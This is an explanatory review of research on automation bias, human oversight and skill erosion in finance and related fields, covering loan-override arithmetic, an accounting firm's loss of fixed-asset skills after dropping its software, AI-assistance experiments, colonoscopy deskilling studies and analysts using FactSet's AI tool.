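# Automation reliance and human oversight in financial and sustainability decisions

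## Relying on a model and checking it: the basic ideas

People in finance make many of their decisions after seeing a model's output, such as a credit score, an earnings forecast, a flood-risk rating for a warehouse or a summary of a company's sustainability report. Researchers who study automation reliance examine when people follow such output, when they reject it, and how often they notice that it is wrong. Much of the vocabulary comes from older work on pilots and industrial plant operators, and it applies fairly well to banks.

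Suppose, for example, that a bakery applies for a $10,000 loan to buy an oven. The bank's credit model estimates an 80 percent chance of repayment, which is below the bank's cut-off, so the system recommends declining the application. The loan officer has also spoken to the owner and knows that the lawsuit on the bakery's record was a dispute with a former landlord that ended last year. Such knowledge, which is hard to put into data fields, is called soft information.

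If the officer decides, using the score as one input, the model serves as decision support. If the bank's software sends out the refusal without anyone looking at it, the bank has fully automated the decision. An override is a final human decision that differs from the model's recommendation, in this case approving the loan.

Human oversight is a person's ability and authority to understand, question, correct or stop what a system does. An officer who reviews a model's scores, for example, needs the ability to recognise a bad score and the authority to depart from it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts oversight by how closely the person is involved in each decision. A person "in the loop" approves each one, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Putting a person in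 the loop does not by itself guarantee better decisions. The same book describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files with and without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

### Following too much and following too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems it fails to flag. Following wrong output is an error of commission. For example, the model counts a repaid loan as still open, and the officer declines the application despite having a bank statement that shows the repayment. Missing a problem because no warning appeared is an error of omission. For example, the bakery's largest customer went bankrupt last week, but the model has no data on the bankruptcy and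 the officer does not check for recent news.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, finds evidence of both errors in aviation and in monitoring tasks with older automation. It also finds automation bias in decisions people make with AI, including medical diagnosis. The size of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts it.

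In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled the suggestions and varied three things: whether the first three of the ten suggestions were right or wrong, whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether accuracy earned a bonus. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong figures. Attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than any demographic trait, and participants sceptical of AI caught more errors. The bonus had no consistent effect.

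Using crowdworkers probably inflates results like these, though, because they have little at stake. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. Loan officers are more like those experts than like Beck's participants.

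Experiments also tend to measure how often people follow wrong recommendations, but not omissions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, could detect people switching to a wrong recommendation but not omissions, because participants had no chance to correct anything before a recommendation appeared. Low rates of bias in such designs do not show how often people fail to look up a customer who is bankrupt.

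Complacency means checking less because a system has usually been right. It overlaps with automation bias, which *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* divides into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, which resembles complacency, a loan officer never opens the applicant's bank statement. In the strong form, the officer reads the statement, sees that it conflicts with the model's score and still defers to the score. Making the statement easier to find could therefore help only with the weak form.

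People sometimes choose to check AI output less. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some said they did this when stakes were low, time was short or they felt confident in the AI, while others had not noticed they were checking less. One participant started verifying again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a model's advice even where it is better than one's own judgement. Beck and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms humans overall. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates reliance, which is something a person does, from trust, which is an attitude. A loan officer who distrusts the score may still follow it because an override means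 an hour of paperwork, so a staff survey about trust is a poor measure of how loans are decided.

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. This makes complementarity possible, meaning that person and model together decide better than either alone. An officer who always accepts the recommendation performs exactly as well as the model, and one who always ignores it performs as well as an officer without a model, so any joint gain has to come from deciding case by case whether to follow the recommendation.

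### Bainbridge's ironies

That choice takes skill, and automation tends to remove the practice that maintains it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument for process plants and flight decks. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator must still do the tasks the designers could not automate, monitor the machine, and take over when it fails.

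An operator who takes over from an automated system needs more skill than normal running requires, because something has usually gone wrong by then. But manual skill fades without use. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people recall well what they use often. They build this knowledge only by acting and seeing the result, and classroom teaching is a weak substitute. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

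Monitoring is also hard, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Having operators write a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the operator has to judge whether the computer is working properly, even though the plant installed it because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may therefore need the largest investment in operator training.

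Bainbridge's points about knowledge apply fully to lending, but those about time pressure apply less. A plant operator may have seconds or minutes to act, while a loan officer may have an afternoon, and Bainbridge grants that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But if software decides the clear approvals and refusals, the officer sees only borderline files and loses sight of the ordinary ones needed for comparison. Feedback is also slower than in a chemical plant, since a loan may take years to go bad.

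Skill erosion is the name for the gradual loss of the ability to do or judge a task that a system now performs. *The Institutional Window* (2026) turns Bainbridge's point about training into a formula. Let π be the share of cases in which the AI fails, φ the rate at which people gain skill from engaging with those failures, and γ the rate at which unused skill fades. To keep skill constant, people must work at least a share h of all cases themselves, where

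h = γ / (φπ + γ).

If φ and γ are equal, people must work 91 percent of cases when the AI fails in one case out of ten. When it fails in one out of a hundred, they must work 99 percent, which leaves the AI only 1 percent. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. The paper also considers people who learn from actively checking correct output. If checking teaches them as much as a failure does, the required share in this example drops to 50 percent, however reliable the AI is. The lower figure therefore depends on people checking the output carefully rather than glancing at it.

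### Better advice, less effort

While Bainbridge described operators who lose the ability to check automation, the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asks in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* whether people who still have that ability will bother to use it. In his model, a recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good enough to interview. A machine sends the recruiter a signal between 0 and 1, and a parameter *a* sets the signal's precision. At *a* = 1 the signal is noise, and as *a* grows the signal approaches certainty. The recruiter uses Bayes' rule to turn the signal into a probability that the candidate is good.

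The recruiter can follow the machine or spend effort C to get the answer right for certain. A right decision is worth 1, and C is less than one half. The effort is worthwhile only if the probability lies between C and 1 − C, where the machine leaves real doubt. A more precise machine gives probabilities closer to 0 or 1, so fewer fall in that range and the recruiter checks fewer cases. Unless the machine is perfect, some of the unchecked decisions are wrong.

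With even starting odds and C = 0.2, the formulas give these figures:

| Precision *a* | Machine alone is right | Recruiter accepts without checking | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 75% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 88% | 74% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 97% | 94% | 1.2% |

In this model, improving the machine from 65 to 75 percent nearly triples the errors that get through, even though nobody misjudges anything. The recruiter knows exactly how good the machine is and puts in less effort because more would not be worth it to the recruiter, but the employer bears the extra errors.

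Dell'Acqua's argument depends heavily on the assumption that effort always succeeds. This assumption also leads to the second theorem, that algorithm aversion improves joint decisions, because an averse recruiter checks more without making mistakes. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption excludes overconfident people who overrule a better machine.

Dell'Acqua then ran an experiment, before language models were common in offices. He hired 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and judged them on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect algorithm, one that was right about 85 percent of the time, one that was right about 75 percent of the time, or no algorithm. The instructions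 stated the algorithm's accuracy, and recruiters got used to it and the task in twelve practice rounds with feedback. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate judgments. After dropping 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, he analysed 5,184 decisions.

Recruiters without an algorithm were right 72.3 percent of the time and spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75 percent algorithm spent about 10 seconds more, while those with the 85 percent algorithm spent about as long as those without one. The difference between the two algorithm groups is very unlikely to be due to chance. Clicks, the other measure of effort, did not differ significantly.

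The evidence on accuracy is less conclusive than the paper's summary suggests. Compared with no algorithm, the weaker algorithm raised the share of right decisions by 3.1 percentage points and the better one by 2.1, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The weaker algorithm's advantage was borderline significant only on a 10-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence (p ≈ 0.05), and most of that advantage came from experienced recruiters. The experiment provides good evidence that people spent less time when they had better advice, but only weak evidence that they made worse decisions.

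In later theoretical work, the effect of a better AI depends on whether the firm measures output or errors. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), workers put the time they save into more projects, so a better AI raises total output as long as they judge its ability correctly. If they overrate it, output can fall as the AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts that, over a wide range, workers who know the error rate let through about as many errors after an improvement as before it. Suppose each further minute of checking catches a fixed share of the errors still in a draft. A sensible worker stops once the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute, and the number of errors left at that point is the same whether the draft began with many or few. A better model therefore shortens the checking. To reduce the errors that get through, the firm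 has to make the output easier to verify, for instance by attaching sources.

An employer can offer a bonus for correct files to encourage checking, but the bonus needed rises as the model makes fewer errors. Suppose the officer values the effort of checking a file at $1, and checking catches half of the model's errors. If the model errs in one file out of ten, checking raises the chance of a correct file by 5 percentage points, so the bonus per correct file has to be $20 to make checking worthwhile. If the model errs in one out of a hundred, the bonus has to be $200. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that when pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard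 Cachon, adds that a firm facing such costs may rationally prefer a less reliable system, or drop the human check and accept occasional failures.

### What a checker has to know

People who check a model without knowing it put their effort in the wrong places. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), workshop participants oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Most of them began by regrading every test by hand. On reflection, they found it more practical to check a subset and to look where they expected the AI to be weak, such as tests with zero or full marks and unusual answers.

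To do the same, a loan officer needs to know what data the model used and what that data leaves out. A model built on loans from years of low interest rates has no information about how borrowers cope when rates double. If the only field for a lawsuit is yes or no, the bakery's quarrel with a landlord counts the same as a fraud claim. The officer also needs to know where the model was tested, since good results on salaried borrowers in cities are weak evidence about farmers, and how its errors vary by group and type of case. An average accuracy of 85 percent can mean 95 percent for established firms and 60 percent for new ones, and an officer who knows only the average will check both kinds equally.

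Much of this information is hard to get for general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues report that developers usually limit what they disclose about training data, and that scores on standard tests do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use. A bank that builds its own credit model should be able to get this information, and it decides whether the officer receives it.

### The arithmetic of overrides

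For yes/no decisions there is a simple way to find out whether a person's overrides help. When officer and model disagree, exactly one of them is right. A right override turns a wrong decision into a correct one, and a wrong override does the reverse. So if officers make n overrides and a share p of them are right, the number of correct decisions changes by

np − n(1 − p) = n(2p − 1).

An office that overrides the model 40 times and is right 30 times (p = 0.75) gains a net 20 correct decisions. A second office that overrides it 200 times and is right 90 times (p = 0.45) loses a net 20, even though it corrects three times as many of the model's errors.

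Overrides break even when half of them are correct. If a model is 85 percent accurate, an officer who overrode it at random would be right 15 percent of the time. To do better than break even, the officer has to pick out cases in which the model errs more than three times as often as it does on average. The officer can do this without being more accurate than the model overall, but has to know where the model is weak.

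Dell'Acqua's recruiters did not improve on the algorithm by overriding it. Those with the 85 percent algorithm departed from it in about 26 percent of cases and were right in about 74 percent of all cases, roughly ten points below what they would have scored by always following it. The formula implies that only about three in ten of their overrides were right. Recruiters with the 75 percent algorithm departed from it in about 47 percent of cases and matched its accuracy, so about half of their overrides were right. These are estimates from regression results, and the exact values are uncertain. Still, they suggest a different problem from the one in the paper's title. The recruiters with the better algorithm spent little time on each file but still overruled the algorithm, mostly wrongly.

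Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equal, which in lending they are not. Let L be the bank's loss if a borrower defaults, g its gain if the borrower repays, and p now the chance of repayment given everything the officer knows, the model's score included. Approving against the model earns pg − (1 − p)L on average, compared with nothing for declining. It pays only if

p > L / (L + g).

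If L and g are equal, the break-even point is again one half. Suppose instead that the bank stands to lose $9,000 and gain $1,000 on the bakery's $10,000 loan, so that the break-even point is 90 percent. At the model's estimate of 80 percent, approving the loan would lose $1,000 on average. Even if the story about the landlord makes the owner seem honest, it justifies an override only if it raises the chance of repayment above 90 percent.

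The same amounts reverse the ranking of the two offices. If the 40 overrides were all approvals against the model, the 30 repaid loans bring in $30,000 and the 10 defaults cost $90,000, so the office with the better record of correct decisions loses $60,000. If the other office's 200 overrides were all refusals of applicants whom the model would have accepted, the 90 right ones avoid $810,000 in losses and the 110 wrong ones forgo $110,000, a net gain of $700,000. Refusing an applicant whom the model would accept raises expected profit whenever the chance of default exceeds g / (L + g), which is 10 percent here.

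A bank can check its approvals by waiting to see who repays, but applicants it refused never got a loan to repay or default on. To learn how many of the 200 refusals were right, the bank would have to estimate from similar borrowers or lend to some of the refused applicants anyway.

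## An accounting firm that forgot how to do the work its software did

An accounting firm in Northern Europe used software for a difficult part of its work and could not tell whether its accountants still knew how to do that part themselves. When the firm dropped the software, it turned out that they largely did not. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the case, using the pseudonym AccComp for the firm and pseudonyms for its staff and systems.

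AccComp has nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenue of about €130 million. One of its units keeps the books for other companies, including energy producers with a lot of expensive equipment. In 2008 the unit started using FAMSyst, a program built for fixed-asset accounting. Seven years later the managers replaced FAMSyst with a general system that had no fixed-asset function, because they wanted all accounting on one platform.

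### One machine, two sets of figures

A fixed asset is something a company owns and uses for years, such as a building or a turbine. Accountants spread its cost over those years and call each year's share depreciation. They calculate it once for the company's accounts and again for its tax return, under different rules.

Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. In the accounts it writes off €10,000 a year for ten years. For tax it deducts 20 percent of whatever value remains each year. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

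| Year | Depreciation in the accounts | Depreciation for tax | Value left in the accounts | Value left for tax | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10,000 | €20,000 | €90,000 | €80,000 | €10,000 |
| 2 | €10,000 | €16,000 | €80,000 | €64,000 | €16,000 |
| 3 | €10,000 | €12,800 | €70,000 | €51,200 | €18,800 |
| 4 | €10,000 | €10,240 | €60,000 | €40,960 | €19,040 |
| 5 | €10,000 | €8,192 | €50,000 | €32,768 | €17,232 |

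Each year the accountant has to record the difference between the two depreciation figures so that the accounts and tax return can be reconciled. The gap grows for four years and then starts to shrink, so in year five the entry changes direction. If nobody makes the entry in the first two years, the records are €16,000 apart for this machine alone. Whoever notices the mismatch later has to work back through every year and every asset to find its source.

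Real cases are more complicated. An earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), explains that Finnish companies can also record depreciation in their accounts and claim the tax deduction later. This requires an additional tax form. Because the official guidance gives little practical advice on how to fill it in and the law changes often, accountants learn the work mostly by doing it.

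FAMSyst took over nearly all of this. An accountant entered the purchase price and the depreciation method, and the program calculated both sets of figures, allocated the difference and printed a report in the layout of the tax form. The vendor updated the program whenever the law changed. It could also show how it had reached a figure, and it supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

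### Reliance, complacency and lost skill

The researchers found the problem by accident in November 2016, when they interviewed 13 people at AccComp about automation in general and three experienced accountants said they were struggling to do fixed-asset work without the software. The researchers kept returning until September 2020. In all, they held 25 interviews with 16 people, including two managers at the vendor and an expert from the national association of accounting firms. They also collected 11 online documents.

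Rinta-Kahila and colleagues drew a causal-loop diagram to explain what had happened. Each arrow means that a change in one thing raises or lowers another, and a chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point is a loop. Loops either counteract a change (balancing) or amplify it (reinforcing).

The diagram starts with the burden of the work, which accountants can reduce in two ways. They can do the task attentively, which builds skill and makes the task easier, but only after a delay. Or they can hand it to the software, which helps immediately. Both are balancing loops, and accountants tend to rely on the software because it helps sooner.

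Reliance on the software then reinforces itself. Because nothing goes wrong, people become complacent and pay less attention to the task. Their skill fades, so they would find the task harder to do themselves and need the software more. Managers also reinforce this reliance. The time saved improves the firm's results, so they see no reason to insist on training, and the accountants' attention drops further.

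At AccComp this attention weakened in three respects:

- **Activity awareness** means knowing what steps the work consists of and what is happening in each. The accountants rarely opened the function that explained FAMSyst's calculations, because they saw little practical use in it.
- **Competence maintenance** means keeping up with the law and the professional rules. One accountant, Amy, recalled tuning out during internal training, since the software would take care of any change in the law anyway.
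- **Output assessment** means checking the result before it goes out. The accountants sent FAMSyst's reports to the tax office without examining them. When the office had questions, another accountant, Mary, pasted in the program's suggested replies.

Explainable software may not keep people alert. The researchers think the explanation function even encouraged reliance, because the accountants knew they could look up an explanation if they needed one.

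### Why nobody noticed

Before the firm adopted FAMSyst, the tax office often sent queries about errors and unclear items. Afterwards it seldom did, and auditors had no complaints. Sue, who had worked at the firm for 15 years, told the researchers that "there was no danger" because the software worked. The software did work, but nobody could tell from its reports whether Sue could have produced them herself.

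Managers had appointed one "key user" who attended outside courses and passed the knowledge on. The other accountants were free to skip the courses, and nobody tested what they knew. The team leader, John, later said that the firm had not recognised that skills could erode, because all was well as long as FAMSyst was running.

AccComp's experience closely fits Bainbridge's warning about systems that rarely fail. The accountants had no FAMSyst failures to learn from, and they had stopped doing the careful checking that might have preserved some of their skill.

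The loss became clear gradually after the switch in 2015. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report in the 2018 paper that the accountants asked for fixed-asset functions in the new system but could not say exactly which ones, because they did not know everything the old program did. The key user, unhappy with the decision, left the firm. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, the entry in the example above. Amy said "we kind of didn't even know" that FAMSyst did this.

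AccComp had to hire the vendor's consultants, who used a spreadsheet to trace the differences and produced correct tax reports. One client asked how it could now trust the firm's figures. When Carol, who headed the unit and knew fixed-asset accounting well, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report.

The accountants relearned the work slowly. They could still open old client files in an offline copy of FAMSyst, and they exported its forms to a spreadsheet to work out the logic behind them. They read the tax rules and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote their own instructions. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent people to Chamber of Commerce courses, which were now compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. The firm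 then automated some repetitive steps again, but it now expected each team to know the work itself and to ask the team leader only as a last resort.

### How far one case goes

The loop is a plausible account of what happened, but the study cannot establish that it is correct. Only four interviewees had lost skills themselves, and they described it in retrospect. Nobody measured their skill before, during or after the FAMSyst period, and the study had no similar firm without the software for comparison. The researchers also showed the model to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who recognised it from their own work. That makes it more credible as a description, but people can recognise a pattern without knowing what causes it.

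Other factors may explain parts of the story. The firm lost its best-informed person at the worst moment, and it moved to a system that left out a necessary step. Even a fully skilled accountant might have missed the allocation for a while if everyone assumed the new system handled it.

One of the accountants in the 2018 paper had never done fixed-asset accounting before the firm adopted the software, and so had no manual skill to lose. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues therefore distinguish losing a skill from never acquiring it. The distinction matters for remedies because a refresher course only suits people who once had the skill.

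FAMSyst also differs from most of the models that banks and investors use because it followed fixed rules and, according to the accountants, was always right. The harm came when the firm removed it. A credit model makes mistakes every day, so an officer who can no longer spot them does damage while the model is still running. But regular mistakes also give staff something to practise on, provided they find out about them. *Navigating the Challenges of Cognitive Automation*, a later teaching case by Rinta-Kahila, Ruissalo and colleagues, places an accounting company's skill erosion in a wider discussion that includes machine learning and language models. The AccComp interviews cannot show whether the loop runs faster or slower with such systems.

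### What happens when researchers take the AI away

Experiments can isolate one part of the loop, the effect of AI help on what people can do without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, with 1,222 online participants in total. In each, one randomly chosen group worked through problems with a GPT-5 chatbot in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

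In the first experiment, which tested fractions, participants who had used the AI solved 57 percent of the final problems, compared with 74 percent for the control group. They also skipped more problems, 20 percent compared with 11 percent. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, and people with a chatbot could solve three without knowing fractions. After all exclusions, the control group had lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group only 6 of 191, so weaker participants probably stayed in the AI group.

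A larger replication fixed this by testing participants before anyone got help. The gap in correct answers shrank, with the AI group solving 71 percent of the problems and the control group 77 percent, but it is still unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.02). The AI group skipped 10 percent and the control group 7 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76 percent of the problems and skipped 8 percent, while the control group solved 89 percent and skipped 1 percent. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people perform worse right after losing AI help, but the evidence that they give up more often is more mixed than the paper's title suggests.

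How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the replication, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these participants solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. The groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have done worse because they cared less about the task.

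Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can do. Neither explanation involves forgetting, and adults who know fractions are unlikely to forget them in 15 minutes. Practice may also explain part of the gap, since the control group had just worked through the earlier problems unaided. The experiments measure a short-term drop in unaided performance. They cannot show whether it lasts until the next day, because the final problems came immediately after the AI was removed.

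### Skill that people never gained

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people who were learning something new. The researchers gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference the paper reports as 17 percent (p = 0.01). The group was not significantly faster on average. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, notes in its summary that the quiz covered ideas participants had used only minutes before. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. The researchers think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had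 to fix them on their own.

Screen recordings showed large differences within the AI group. Twelve people handed the coding to the assistant, gradually came to do so, or repeatedly had it debug their code, and they averaged below 40 percent on the quiz. Another twelve, who asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, averaged 65 percent or more. Seven of these twelve asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, and as a group they were faster than everyone except the people who delegated everything. The groups were small and people chose how to use the assistant, so the pattern needs to be tested in a further experiment.

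The trial measures skill that people never gained. Its participants resemble the accountant who started with FAMSyst and had never done the task by hand, rather than Sue, who once knew how to do the work but forgot. The trial is also much stronger evidence than a comparison of marks, such as the one in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). Students in that study scored far higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it. According to the paper, the gap should not be attributed to AI, because assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes.

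### Endoscopists before and after

The most direct measurements of professionals losing a skill they once had come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected polyps on the screen while the doctor works.

Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish endoscopists performed without AI, comparing the three months before their centres introduced an AI system with the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a kind of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The drop may reflect skill loss within months, but the study had no control group, and a change in the patients or the season could also have lowered the figure.

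A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
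|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a 95 percent interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Norwegian data therefore do not fit a lasting loss as large as the Polish study's estimate of 0.69, though they do fit a smaller one. The two studies also counted different growths, which limits the comparison. The result for the inexperienced group is harder to interpret, because its members gained more than a year of practice during the trial and some did very few examinations in the last phase.

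The timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that, unlike the programmers, trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, although the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists.

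An endoscopist using AI still steers the camera and looks at the whole bowel, so they practise the skill every day, whereas FAMSyst's users stopped doing the calculation altogether. Skills plausibly erode more slowly when people keep doing the task and the AI only adds a signal. No study here tests this directly, but if so, a loan officer who reads the file before seeing the score would lose skill more slowly than one who receives a finished recommendation.

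### Is the lost skill worth keeping?

People often lose skills to technology, usually without harm. Few drivers of automatic cars miss changing gears by hand. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues agree, and add that maintaining an obsolete skill takes time from learning a useful one. AccComp's accountants could make the same case about their own lost skills. FAMSyst did the work well, they liked their jobs better with it, and the trouble started only when managers took it away. The vendor's consultants also still had the knowledge.

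The vendor had taken over the accountants' knowledge but not their legal responsibility for clients' records. According to the 2018 paper by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, misconduct in tax reporting can bring a higher tax bill for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant. The arrangement also meant AccComp would have had little bargaining power if the vendor had raised its prices.

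Accountants can be accountable without doing every calculation by hand. In the example of the €100,000 machine, nobody needs to work out 20 percent of €51,200 on paper, but the accountant does need to know that the difference between the two depreciation figures requires its own entry, and to notice when that entry is missing. AccComp's staff had lost both the routine of doing the work and the knowledge of what had to be done, and that knowledge is much harder to call obsolete. The objection would succeed if the vendor also accepted liability for the reports and someone competent checked them, because AccComp's accountants could then safely forget the whole procedure.

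### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Skill is hard to measure directly, so Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest watching for signs that attention is weakening. A manager can ask whether staff keep up with the rules, examine reports before sending them, and can describe the steps the software performs. The answers also help the manager decide how much of each part of a task is safe to automate. The researchers add that AccComp could have used stronger controls and made skill retention part of performance reviews. In the 2018 paper, they propose that managers require staff to use the software's explanation function.

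A firm could go further and have each accountant process a few assets by hand every quarter, or remove the allocation entry from a test report and see who notices. Either check would have taken a few hours' work and given AccComp the signal it lacked, exposing the problem years before 2015.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues did not test their safeguards and leave that to future research. AccComp's recovery shows that accountants can relearn the work under pressure, but it does not show that the same courses and workshops would have prevented the loss while FAMSyst was running. The nearest thing to a test is a 2025 school trial by Bastani and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues. Pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards on their own, and a version designed to act as a tutor reduced some of the harm. But these pupils were still learning the skill, and an accounting firm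 also has to keep experienced staff from losing skills they already have.

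## Stock analysts given an AI research platform

Stock analysts mostly use AI to collect and summarise material and then make the forecast themselves, whereas AccComp's accountants left a whole task to their software. The analysts keep practising their judgement, but they also have more to read and weigh up, so busy analysts may forecast worse.

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage or investment bank and writes research on listed companies for investors. A typical report forecasts the company's earnings per share, which is its profit divided by its number of shares. Many also give a target price, the price the analyst expects the share to trade at in a year. *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry* (Christ, Kim and Yip, 2025) explains that analysts build financial models from company reports and data they collect from customers, suppliers and competitors. Analysts also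 maintain relationships with company managers and large investors, who are a likely source of soft information. The paper cites a Citibank estimate that analysts spend 30 to 40 percent of their time collecting and analysing research by hand.

### Measuring a forecast against its peers

Some companies are much easier to forecast than others, so researchers usually compare an analyst with others who cover the same company. One common measure is

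accuracy = (median error of all analysts − this analyst's error) / standard deviation of all analysts' errors,

where "all analysts" means everyone who forecast that company's earnings in the previous 90 days.

Suppose a company earns $2.00 per share and an analyst had forecast $1.94, an error of 6 cents. If the median error was 10 cents and the standard deviation 8 cents, the analyst scores (10 − 6) / 8 = 0.5. A positive score means the analyst was more accurate than the typical peer. New forecasts usually score above zero on average, because the analysts making them have seen more recent news than those who forecast two months earlier.

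### What changed after FactSet added AI

Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, used this measure to study FactSet, a financial data vendor that added generative AI to its platform on 14 December 2023. The new tool, Mercury, answers questions in plain language from FactSet's databases, draws charts and assembles presentations. Existing subscribers got it at no extra cost.

The researchers gathered 46,853 report-firm pairs from January 2022 to October 2024 (a report on two companies counts as two pairs). The reports came from 21 brokerages, and JPMorgan and Wells Fargo wrote about 60 percent of them. The average team had three analysts and followed 22 companies. GPT-4o-mini counted the sources, topics and analytical methods in each report. Two students checked a sample of its work. By the stricter reading of their answers, it had missed or misidentified about 3 percent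 of sources, 11 percent of topics and 9 percent of methods.

Xue and colleagues compared the change in reports that cite FactSet with the change in reports that do not, because ChatGPT was spreading through the industry at the same time and would have made a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. They also adjusted for the analyst, the report date, and anything that affected a given company or brokerage in a given year.

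Relative to other reports, those citing FactSet gained 26 percent more sources, 24 percent more topics and 21 percent more methods. Part of this gain came from the reports being longer. Among reports of similar length, text sources increased by 0.9 per report, compared with 2.3 overall. Reports citing FactSet were also 3.3 percentage points more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement, compared with an average likelihood of 29 percent.

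But relative accuracy fell by 0.157. In the example above, that would add about 1.3 cents to the analyst's error. The average score in the sample was 0.435, so FactSet reports lost more than a third of the usual lead over older forecasts. Investors also seem to have reacted less to these reports, since the rise in trading around publication was smaller by about a fifth of the average.

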